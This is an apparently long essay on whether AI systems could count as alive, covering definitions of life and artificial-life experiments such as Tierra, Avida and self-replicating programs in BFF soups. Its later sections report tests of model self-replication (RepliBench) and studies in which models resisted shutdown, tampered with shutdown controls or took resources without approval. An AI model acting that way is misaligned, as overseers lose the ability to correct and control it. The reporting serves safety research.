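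Machery considers combining the definitions, so that something is alive if it meets all of them, or any one of them. But each combination is another definition, and we would still need a reason to prefer it. He has some sympathy for letting each discipline use its own definition, though accepting this means conceding his main point.

He argues persuasively that we shouldn't expect one correct definition to settle whether AI is alive. We can still ask which of the properties an artificial system has. Evolution and self-repair are real whatever we call them, and they have different consequences. A system that evolves may get around its makers' restrictions, but we needn't expect that of one that merely uses a lot of electricity.

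### Simulating life and realising it

Christopher Langton, who launched artificial life as a field, argued in 1989 that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. If so, software with the right organisation would be alive. This claim is called strong artificial life, to distinguish it from the uncontroversial idea that computers can help biologists study life. In 1986, Langton had hoped for models so life-like that they would become "examples of life themselves" (quoted in Machery).

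There is a decent argument for Langton's view. A cat replaces most of its atoms over its lifetime and remains the same living cat, so no particular atoms matter. This raises the question of whether the kind of atom matters.

The biologist Howard Pattee objected, also in 1989, that Langton's supporters were confusing simulations with realisations. A simulation represents a process in symbols that somebody interprets, whereas a realisation carries out the process. An artificial heart realises pumping because it moves blood, while a computer model of a heart moves none, however detailed it is. Elliott Sober makes a related point in *Learning from functionalism* (2010), a chapter first published in 1991. He distinguishes using computers to work out the consequences of a biological model from the much bolder idea that something in the computer is alive. Even if organisms could be made of many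 different materials, it wouldn't follow that running a program is enough to make one.

A common objection to calling simulated life alive is that a simulation lacks the physical properties of what it simulates. Stevan Harnad argues in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* that virtual life can no more be alive than a virtual forest fire can be hot.

Simulating a storm does not produce a storm, but some processes do happen when they are simulated. A simulated calculator really adds. If we type in 2 + 2, we get 4, and the answer is as useful as one from a physical calculator. Whether simulating a process also carries it out depends on whether the process consists of handling information or of acting on particular kinds of matter.

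A computer can simulate copying or actually carry it out. If a biologist's spreadsheet shows a population of rabbits growing from 100 to 120, a number has changed but nothing has reproduced. Now suppose a computer's memory contains 100 small programs, each 80 instructions long, which copy themselves until there are 120. The memory now holds 1,600 more instructions, and each new program can make further copies. If memory is limited, the new programs leave less room for others. This copying is real, and if it sometimes introduces errors and some versions copy themselves faster, then variation and selection are real too.

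Programmers can simulate feeding by giving a software creature a number called "energy", which rises when the creature "eats". The creature dies when the number reaches zero. But the number doesn't power anything, because the computer runs on electricity and would keep running if the programmers deleted the number. So software can actually meet Joyce's definition of life, except for the requirement that the system be chemical, but it only simulates metabolism in Boden's stricter senses.

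It remains unclear what the living thing would be. In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, Olson (1997) considers whether it could be pure information, a process, an inhabitant of an artificial world or a piece of hardware. He concludes that strong artificial life amounts to the claim that programming a computer can bring parts of its hardware to life. This sounds odder than Langton's version, partly because a program can move to different memory cells and keep running. A supporter of Langton would say that a cat also moves to different atoms. But the cat itself builds new atoms into its body, whereas the memory cells were already there.

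### Six test cases

The table below compares the accounts on six cases. A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. A digital organism is a program in an artificial-life experiment that copies itself with random errors and competes with other programs. The table uses "metabolism" in Boden's strictest sense, because even a fire has a metabolism in the loosest sense.

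| | Joyce's definition | Joyce's, without "chemical" | Metabolism | Autopoiesis | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | No, it passes on no differences | No | No | No | Neither life nor alive |
| Mule | Not as an individual | Not as an individual | Yes | Yes | Life; whether alive is unclear |
| Virus | Evolves, but relies on a cell | Same | No | No, the cell makes its parts | Life, and alive while it spreads |
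| Computer worm | No | Usually no, its copies are identical | No | No | Life, but probably not alive |
| Digital organism | No | Yes, if relying on a computer is allowed | No | No | Life, and arguably alive |
| Language model, data centre and company | No | Unclear, since people do the copying | Only through the staff | Only if people and suppliers count as parts | Life; alive only as part of a larger system |

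A digital organism evolves, which a mule can't do, but it doesn't maintain a body as a mule does. A virus is closer to a digital organism than to a mule. If we say that a virus isn't self-sustained because it needs a cell, we should say the same of a digital organism, which needs a computer.

For the language model, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The weights on their own are a file that does nothing. The data centre uses energy, but its chips wear out and it can't replace them. If we include the company, the system replaces its chips, but it buys them from other companies. A system that makes all its own parts would have to include chip factories, mines and power stations, and so most of the industrial economy. That system might well count as self-producing, but it contains millions of people, who were already alive, so it would be hard to call it a new form of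 life that consists of AI.

### Does AI already pass Haseltine's test?

Haseltine defines life by four properties, which are reproduction, variation, selection, and the use of energy from the environment to achieve the other three. He says AI systems have all four. His definition resembles Joyce's but leaves out the words "chemical" and "self-sustained".

AI systems vary, and they use a lot of energy. They also undergo selection, because companies and users keep some models and abandon others. Selection by people doesn't rule out life, since breeders select dogs and dogs are alive. Reproduction is much harder to find, because it isn't obvious what is reproducing.

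A model could be said to reproduce when its weights are copied from one computer to another. An engineer, or a program that an engineer set up, starts the copying. The copies are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. Training a successor could also count as reproduction. The successor differs from the earlier model, but developers often start it from fresh random weights, so it doesn't inherit what the earlier model learned the way a puppy inherits its mother's genes. It gets its design, code and training text from people who decide what to keep.

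Haseltine's best example is fine-tuning. Someone copies a model, changes the weights slightly and publishes the result, and other people then copy and change the new version. Each model inherits most of its weights, and the popular ones leave more descendants. This looks quite like evolution, except that people still make the copies.

Haseltine compares AI to a virus to answer this kind of objection. A virus's genome does nothing by itself, he says, but inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to make copies. People depend on the Earth's atmosphere and food chain, viruses depend on cells, and AI depends on data centres. He is right that something can be dependent and still be alive. However, biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive because cells assemble them, whereas the atmosphere only sustains people, who produce their own offspring. An AI that resembled a virus would therefore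 be a disputed case too.

The resemblance is also weaker than it looks. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on a virus with only about 5,400 DNA letters. Of the 285 designs they put into bacteria, only 16 produced working viruses. The bacteria supplied the machinery in every case, so the outcome depended on whether the genome contained the right instructions for making the virus.

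Unlike a virus's genome, a model's weights contain no instructions for copying themselves. If we replaced every weight with a random number, the model would produce gibberish, but a computer could copy the file just as well as before. People wouldn't bother to copy it, so the weights do affect how many copies exist, but only because people want models that work. An AI agent that copied its own weights to a new computer and ran them there would be much more like a virus.

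A study that had not yet been peer-reviewed treats people as the hosts instead, according to the Czech television report *Vědci z Harvardu připodobňují šíření umělé inteligence k šíření viru* (ČT24). Its researchers argue that language models meet biological and mathematical definitions of a virus, because using AI weakens some of people's abilities and so makes them more likely to use it again. Treating people as the hosts more accurately identifies who spreads the models. But the study is theoretical and has no data of its own, and many non-living things also spread through human habits.

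In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, alexwasburne, who has a doctorate in theoretical biology, points out that most tools have "replicated" through people. Obsidian blades, for example, gave rise to spears, swords, scalpels and butter knives. Knives vary, people copy the ones that work best, and making them takes energy. If reproduction through people is enough, knives pass Haseltine's test along with AI. If it isn't, Haseltine has to show that AI systems reproduce in some stronger sense, and the fact that people copy weights and train successors doesn't show this.

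Some living things rely on people to reproduce. Commercial bananas have no working seeds, so growers plant shoots cut from existing plants. But the banana plant grows each shoot itself, cell by cell, and will grow more without the grower's help. Hossaini draws a similar contrast in *Modelling the Threat from AI* between organisms, which harness energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, and current AI systems, which pursue goals that someone else has assigned.

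Haseltine's claim that AI is alive by any working biological definition is wrong, because Joyce's definition is a biological one and the word "chemical" in it excludes AI. Autopoiesis and Boden's strictest sense of metabolism also exclude today's models, unless we count the people who maintain them as parts of the system. Haseltine's weaker claim, that AI is the "early emergence" of a new form of life, is more plausible, because a future system might do for itself what people now do for it.

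### Life, consciousness and moral status

If an AI system were alive, it wouldn't necessarily be conscious. Bacteria are alive, and few people think they feel anything. Haseltine says his definition requires neither a nervous system nor pain.

Something might be conscious without being alive. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, describes how the rise of AI seemed to show that machines could do some kinds of thinking without being alive, which led many philosophers to pay less attention to the link between life and mind. But the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, a chatbot that isn't alive probably isn't conscious either, but a living artificial system might still be no more conscious than a bacterium.

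Whether a system has moral status, meaning that we owe it consideration for its own sake, is a further question. Machery notes that some environmental ethicists want to extend rights to every living thing, so it would matter a great deal to them whether an AI system was alive. Most of us, though, kill bacteria whenever we wash our hands and don't worry about it. People who believe that moral status depends on the capacity to suffer would want to know whether the system can suffer, which they could not learn from any of these accounts of life.

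## Has self-replication or evolution arisen in software without being designed?

Programmers have written self-copying programs for decades, but the argument about new forms of life depends on whether copying and evolution can begin without anyone programming them. Since the 1940s, researchers have built a series of artificial worlds, supplying less and less of the design themselves, from a complete organism to a few rules and some random numbers.

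### A machine designed throughout

The mathematician John von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine in the 1940s. It is a pattern in a cellular automaton, on a grid like the Game of Life's but with 29 possible states per cell instead of two. The pattern needs an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 cells, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025).

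The machine has an arm that can build whatever pattern a tape describes, so it can reproduce by reading a tape that describes the machine itself. The tape doesn't also have to describe itself, which would lead to an endless regress, because von Neumann had the machine use the tape twice. The machine first follows the tape as instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, though von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew DNA's structure.

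Von Neumann made his self-reproducing machine elaborate partly to rule out trivial copying, such as red dye spreading through a glass of water, which nobody would call reproduction. In 1984, Langton published a much smaller pattern that could also copy itself by reading a description, a loop of 86 cells in an automaton with eight states. Both von Neumann and Langton had worked out every step of the copying in advance.

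### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built a system called Tierra in 1990. He wrote one self-copying program by hand and released it into a simulated computer, where copying sometimes introduced errors. The system removed the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Ray contributed to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories.

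Programs in Tierra find their own copying code by searching for a short marker, and the search can end in a neighbour's code. Some mutants had no copying code and reproduced by running a neighbour's. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so they took less work to copy. Other programs then evolved markers that the parasites couldn't match, and some parasites evolved ways round this. Hyper-parasites captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Groups of similar programs also came to rely on one another's code, and cheats appeared that exploited these groups.

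Ray designed the copying program and a language that could survive mutations. He also let programs run each other's code, which the parasites required. But he hadn't planned the parasites, so Tierra is a clear case of life-like behaviour that its designer did not foresee.

### What Avida needed rewards for

Avida also starts with a handwritten program that copies itself with errors, but experimenters can reward its digital organisms for doing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how something complicated can evolve. The first organism had 50 instructions, but it needed only 15 to copy itself efficiently, and the other 35 did nothing.

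The most complex of the nine calculations the researchers rewarded, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms had only one logical instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus other instructions to move the numbers around, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

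An organism that performed a calculation ran faster and so left more offspring. The simplest calculations doubled its speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then varied which calculations earned a reward:

| Calculations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler ones | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
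| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Populations rewarded for every calculation did better at evolving EQU because selection preserved the simpler calculations, whose code EQU could reuse. No particular simpler calculation was essential. Populations rewarded only for EQU tried more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so a blind search had almost no chance of finding EQU.

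In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, its evolution depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared one step earlier. Lenski and colleagues had chosen the goal and the rewards but not the solutions, which differed every time and used between 17 and 43 instructions.

### Outcomes that the experimenters tried to prevent

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, once tried to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

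Ofria made the inputs in the test as random as those outside it. Some organisms then evolved to randomly skip the calculations that sped up their replication. One that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution...* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes another experiment, which rewarded organisms for following a trail of food. The organisms could sense food and turns but not the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. But in one run an organism scored perfectly because its lineage had evolved a way to count its steps.

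Avida organisms also evolved an unplanned way to double their genomes. They copy themselves one instruction at a time, in a loop that checks after each copy whether it has reached the end of the genome. A mutation could add a second copy instruction to the loop, so that it checked only after every two copies. If the genome had 51 instructions, the loop copied the last one and then the first one again before checking, so it missed the end and stopped only after copying 102.

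Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often digital evolution surprises people. But the stories show that evolution can get around a restriction without any organism understanding the restriction. In all these cases, though, people had already supplied a program that could copy itself.

### Copying from random bytes

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a designed self-replicator. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their language, BFF, only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions, and nearly all the others do nothing.

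In each round, or epoch, the system pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into a string of 128 bytes. It runs the joined string as one program for a limited number of steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the "soup". Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner while it runs. In most experiments, the system also changes a few bytes at random. The system itself never copies a program, and no score determines which programs survive.

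A simplified example with programs of nine characters shows how one of them can copy itself. The language has two movable pointers, a read head and a write head, which both start at the first character. The example needs five instructions:

- `[` and `]` mark the start and end of a loop, which repeats until the read head reaches a zero.
- `{` moves the write head one place to the left. From the first place, it goes round to the last.
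- `.` copies the character at the read head to the write head's position.
- `>` moves the read head one place to the right.

Suppose the program on the left meets a partner made of letters that do nothing:

```
start             [{.>]>.{[   abcdefghi
after 1 copy      [{.>]>.{[   abcdefgh[
after 2 copies    [{.>]>.{[   abcdefg{[
after 3 copies    [{.>]>.{[   abcdef.{[
after 9 copies    [{.>]>.{[   [{.>]>.{[
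```

The loop reads from left to right but writes from right to left, so it copies the program backwards. This works because the program is a palindrome. After nine copies, the partner has become a second replicator, and further copying changes nothing. When the system cuts the string in half, it leaves two replicators. One of the replicators that arose in the experiments works in the same way, with mirror-image code at the two ends of its 64 bytes.

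If the letters had come first, the system would have skipped them and run the loop, and the replicator would have overwritten its own code with letters, starting from the end. In a real soup, instructions in the first program can also damage a replicator that comes second, so a new replicator can easily disappear before it spreads.

To find out how the first replicator arises, the researchers gave every byte in one run a unique label that moved with it whenever a program copied it. Programs were copying stray bytes and fragments into one another long before there was a replicator. Around epoch 2,355, some of these pieces came together on one string to form a working copying loop. This replicator did badly when zeros spread through the soup, probably because a zero ends the loop. A new family of replicators eventually took over.

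Checking every program for self-replication would have been difficult, so the researchers looked for the effect of a takeover on the whole soup. They used this measure:

information per byte, from how often each value occurs − compressed size per byte

In a random soup, each byte carries 8 bits of information and compression saves nothing, so the measure is 8 − 8 = 0. If the soup consists of copies of one program whose 64 bytes are all different, each byte carries 6 bits, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the measure is close to 6.

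Replicators took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs of about 16,000 epochs each. To check whether they had been there from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found only three takeovers. When they planted one handwritten replicator in each soup, it took over within 128 epochs 22% of the time. These results suggest that fewer than 2% of random soups contained a replicator at the start.

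Random mutation wasn't necessary either, since replicators took over about as often without it. When the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, replicators took over in about half the soups. In those runs, every new byte after the start came from programs altering themselves or each other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly through this kind of interaction, and only to a small extent through lucky starting strings or mutations.

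### Is chance enough?

In July 2026 a team including two of the original researchers revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) had built a test for individual replicators. It runs a program next to random noise, then runs the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and continues for five generations. The researchers repeat the whole test several times, and a program passes if enough of its bytes survive. This let them separate the appearance of the first replicator from its spread through the soup.

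They compared the soup with a much simpler search, which generates random strings and tests each one:

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with bytes as common as those the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, half instructions on average | 450,000 |
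| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup outperformed the simplest random search by a factor of about six. But random strings with more instructions outperformed the soup, which suggests that much of the soup's advantage comes from changing the mix of bytes. The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program apart. The researchers used a version of BFF that makes copying a little easier, but found very similar results in other versions.

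Interactions in the soup change only 1% or 2% of the bytes, while generating a random string replaces all of them, so a search that mutates 1% of the bytes at a time may be a fairer comparison. That search needed 440 million programs when all byte values were equally likely, but only about a million with the best mix of values.

The team also tested whether replicators have to form from small pieces that join into larger ones. They cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits that allowed copying. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over the soup, so anyone measuring only its compressibility would have concluded that none had formed.

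The re-analysis does not change the basic finding that replicators arise from random bytes and spread without any score. Interactions alone can produce them, as the runs without mutation had shown, and only interactions let them take over. But interaction is not an especially powerful way to find the first replicator, and copying in BFF is simple enough to arise by chance.

### Copying and problem-solving together

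A replicator that can only copy itself is not very life-like. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying and a more useful ability could arise together. They divided about half a million programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor, into 32 groups. Each group had its own formula to calculate, such as a quadratic.

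Programs that gave correct answers to three test inputs had up to a 100% chance of interacting with another program, compared with 30% for those that failed. The system did not copy programs, so a neighbour's copy would eventually overwrite any program that could solve its problem but not copy itself.

Self-replication and problem solving both arose from random bytes, and each affected the other. The first replicators copied two bytes at a time and used all 32 bytes of the program. As they spread, they overwrote programs that had solved problems, so the number of solved problems fell. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and needed only a few bytes for copying. This left room for calculation, and the number of solved problems rose. These compact replicators also took over, though more slowly, when there were no problems to solve, because they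 survived mutations better.

When the researchers removed LDIR and the instructions most similar to it from the language, another compact replicator evolved that used a loop built around a different instruction. When there were no problems to solve, this replicator had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

In some runs the researchers penalised programs for taking too many steps during the test. A few programs then evolved to stop early in the test but not when they met another program. Whether they stopped early depended on a number that was almost always above zero in the test and always zero outside it. Ofria's organisms had got round his test in a similar way.

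### How much was undesigned?

Nobody wrote the replicators in the soup, so in that sense they were undesigned. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues were hoping for them and chose rules that made copying easy. They based BFF on an existing language, replacing its input and output instructions with instructions for copying a byte from one head to the other. They also let programs overwrite their partners and gave every program the same length.

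The choice of programming language strongly affects how readily self-replication arises. In one version of Forth, a program that starts with a particular byte copies that byte into the program it is paired with. About one program in 256 starts with this byte, or around 500 in a soup of 131,072 programs. Programs that copied their whole length evolved from these and took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs.

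SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, is at the other extreme. The shortest replicator the team could write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version. These handwritten replicators often took over the soup when planted there, but no replicator arose from random bytes, even after billions of runs. The chance of getting 25 particular bytes in a row is about one in 10⁶⁰. Many other strings might also work, but evidently too few for one to appear by chance in those runs. The researchers suspect that whether replicators arise depends heavily on the length of the shortest one, though probably not on that alone.

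The Z80 results make it harder to dismiss the self-replication as rigged. Engineers designed that chip for ordinary computing and gave it a block-copy instruction because programs often need to move data. Many real computers can copy data with a short program. But the researchers still set up the conditions. Computer engineers usually try to keep programs apart, whereas the researchers let random programs share memory and prevented them from reaching outside it.

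Cotler and colleagues point out that these experiments also supply the machinery that builds the copies. Von Neumann's machine contains the arm that builds its offspring, whereas a program in the soup contains only a description and relies on the system that runs it to do the building. The soup therefore shows how a description can come to copy itself, but not how the machinery that carries out the description originates.

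### Is a universal computer enough?

Von Neumann's design relied on a universal automaton, one that can carry out any computation. Cotler and colleagues proved that universality does not guarantee that self-replication is possible, by building a universal system that cannot support self-replicators.

The automaton is a row of cells containing "heads", each of which moves along the row, reading and writing symbols. A single head can carry out any computation, which makes the automaton universal. But two heads that come close together immediately stop. Each head also leaves arrows in the cells it visits, and a head that enters cells marked by another stops too. Heads can therefore copy symbols indefinitely, but they can't exchange information or work together to produce a new head, and nothing else in the automaton can copy one.

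The proof shows that the automaton does not meet even a deliberately weak requirement for self-replication. The requirement is only that a pattern of limited size change over time and produce any number of copies that behave in the same way.

Many programming languages allow a program that prints its own text. The printed text does nothing until some machine runs it, and the program hasn't made another machine, so such programs don't contradict the result.

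A stronger kind of universality guarantees that an automaton contains self-replicators. An automaton has it if it can reproduce the behaviour of every other automaton with the same number of dimensions, cell by cell, using only local translations between them. The Game of Life can do this, so it contains self-replicators. Rule 110 is universal in the weaker sense, but nobody knows whether it contains self-replicators. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it does.

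A system that can compute anything may still not allow self-replication, and SUBLEQ shows that a replicator may never appear even where one is possible. The argument that artificial systems could become a new form of life therefore can't rely on complexity or computing power alone. It also needs conditions that make copying possible and easy to find.

### Why does evolution in software run out of novelty?

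Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for about four billion years. Researchers call this open-ended evolution, and have found it much harder to create in software than self-replication. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the behaviour that arose in Tierra as interesting but limited. In some of their own experiments, one generation of replicators replaced another, but in others the replicators stayed broadly similar, and very short ones hardly changed.

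Progress is also hard to measure. The 2014 Avida study *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* warns that without an objective way to measure the complexity of an organism's traits, rhetoric can replace research. It is easier to count how many problems from a fixed list a population solves, but that count is little evidence of whether the population would go on to invent problems of its own.

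Selection often favours simplicity. Tierra's parasites succeeded partly because they were shorter than their hosts. In Coreworld, an artificial world from around 1990, replicators of just two instructions often took over. A more complex replicator that the experimenters planted there eventually died out because it made errors when copying itself.

Selection can even stop new variation from arising. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms with fewer mutations do better in the short run. When experimenters let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, expecting this to improve the results, the rate fell to zero, which made long-term adaptation impossible. Lehman and colleagues report that this problem goes away when selection isn't focused on short-term success.

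Difficult abilities also need easier ones to build on, as the EQU experiment showed. Cicala and colleagues tested this in their soup by giving a single problem to an entire population of 524,288 programs, 32 times the size of each group in the main experiment. In separate runs for each of the 32 problems, these populations solved at most 15, all among the easiest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

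Programs solved many more problems when all the groups ran together and 5% of interactions were with a partner chosen from the whole soup. Code that had solved an easy problem could then spread to a group working on a harder one. With no exchange between groups, programs solved nothing harder than formulas for a straight line. Too much exchange also made the harder problems more difficult to solve. When half of all interactions could cross between groups, programs solved fewer problems than at 5%.

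Programs solved more of the difficult problems when the researchers built copying into the system than when programs had to evolve their own means of copying. This was because programs with built-in copying could use all 32 bytes for calculation, and their offspring inherited the code exactly. Programs that had to copy themselves, however, reached their solutions by a wider variety of routes.

Coevolution, in which organisms adapt to one another, may keep evolution going for longer than a fixed list of problems would, because each adaptation changes the conditions the others face. Tierra's parasites and hosts are an example of coevolution. But the size of the programs and the rules of their world still limit what can evolve. Cicala and colleagues expanded their system to 64 groups, and some programs evolved to calculate formulas containing x⁶. The programs still had only 32 bytes and could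 not solve problems together.

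## Which properties of living things do present AI systems have?

The replicators in BFF arose in a world that researchers had built hoping to see them, but companies build chatbots and AI agents to do useful work. (An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools so that it can carry out tasks with many steps.) A life-like property in a chatbot or agent would support the four-step argument if the property belongs to the system itself, rather than to the people who maintain it, and if nobody designed the property into it.

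### Copying

When a company runs a popular model on many machines, or someone downloads openly published weights, people or programs that people wrote still do the copying.

To copy itself, an agent would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, install itself there and avoid removal. RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests these skills. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

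AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete every stage in turn without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves to a new computer and stay there. These results are more than a year old, so they may understate what newer models can do.

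*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls autonomous replication "speculative". It reviews 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Only two dealt with replication, and their results conflicted. Neither showed a model replicating repeatedly, without human help, despite realistic obstacles. In later demonstrations, such as the one in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models have copied themselves, including their weights, to other computers.

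AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench, which tests the ability to replicate, wouldn't mean that a model would try to replicate unprompted. AISI had seen no evidence of a model doing so. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), citing work by Pan and colleagues as self-replication without explicit prompting. Uuk and colleagues count work by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that models can replicate, but note that it didn't demonstrate the whole process.

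Some models can copy themselves in tests, and this ability is probably a by-product of their training. Developers train agents to buy services, install software and move files because customers want these things done, and self-replication takes much the same skills. Outside tests, people still do the copying, so this property only partly meets the conditions.

### Energy and repair

A living cell spends much of its energy on upkeep. It replaces damaged proteins and repairs its membrane and DNA.

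A bacterium repairs itself, but a language model depends on technicians to repair the machines it runs on. If everyone who worked at a data centre went home, the machines would run for a while, but nobody would repair the ones that failed.

When a machine running an AI model breaks, software can move the work to another machine, so the model can keep running through some failures without anyone stepping in. This is a little like healing, but engineers designed the software, and it only works while there are spare machines.

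Self-maintenance is the property listed here that present AI systems most clearly lack. It isn't even clear what a model's body would be. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip works on several conversations at once.

### Do models try to survive?

In tests during 2025 and 2026, some models acted to avoid shutdown or replacement. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2025 study that put 16 leading models into invented crises and found that models sometimes resisted shutdown, even by harmful means. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions later tests in which agents interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task, and others in which models acted to keep another model running.

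We can't learn from invented crises how often this happens in ordinary work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which was against the rules in most versions. In one task, the agent had to finish some analyses before the company switched off the computer it was using. It could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts had nothing to do with survival, such as taking computing credits from another team without approval.

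The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about 57 of those. They took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, while the other eight models took it in about 2%. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

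One explanation for such behaviour is instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Some subgoals, including survival, help with almost any final goal. An agent with a report to write can't write it after being switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to live. If this explanation is right, self-preservation could arise without anyone designing it in any system that pursues goals competently, as the four-step argument requires.

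The models took the shortcut more often when the official procedure was blocked, which fits this explanation. But it fits equally well with a model that has learned to complete tasks and has no tendency to preserve itself once the task is over. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results describe what the models did and don't identify the cause.

Other researchers suspect that models argue for their own survival because they imitate their training text, which includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on written examples of an assistant defending its continued operation. In one example, the assistant is asked "Are you alive?" and answers that it isn't alive biologically, but that a shutdown would lose unfinished work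 and everything it had learned about the user. When the researchers tested the models in 36 situations involving threats such as shutdown and replacement, in conversations of up to eight turns, the models now argued for their own survival. Examples in text are therefore enough to produce the behaviour, though this doesn't prove that ordinary models acquired it that way.

The tests themselves may also produce some of this self-preserving behavior. According to Uuk and colleagues, the 2025 crisis scenarios left the model no way to preserve its goal except a harmful act. A model might treat such a scenario as a puzzle with one solution, or as a part to play. Some models justified their actions by their value to the company and didn't mention any interest of their own. In another study, models showed self-preserving behavior much less once the researchers stopped telling them explicitly that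 training would change their values. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown in earlier tests.

Uuk and colleagues rate self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but is poor, not that self-preservation is improbable.

### Does a model have anything to lose?

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the whole debate rests on confusing two meanings of "goal". He describes the goals of an evolved creature as lasting drives, tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive, and those of a computer system as narrow targets that depend on the context and have no self behind them.

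Boudry's argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Neither a moth with deceptive wing markings nor its genes are aware of the deception, but the genes benefit because they become more common if it works. Boudry says a language model in use doesn't benefit in this way, since its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. It can therefore appear to deceive selfishly without doing so, just as a chatbot can declare love without feeling it.

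Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Boudry quotes, defends talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive". Predictions based on motives can work whether or not the system cares about anything, as they do for a chess engine.

The replies are right about how dangerous these systems are, and Boudry partly accepts this when he remarks that a virus may not want to kill you but can still do a lot of damage. His argument is stronger on whether the systems are alive. Living things have self-preserving behaviour because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A model that pleads for its life because people in its training text did so has the behaviour without that history. It might still acquire a stake in its own survival if its behaviour came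 to determine how many copies of it existed, which would require selection.

### The swarm of July 2026

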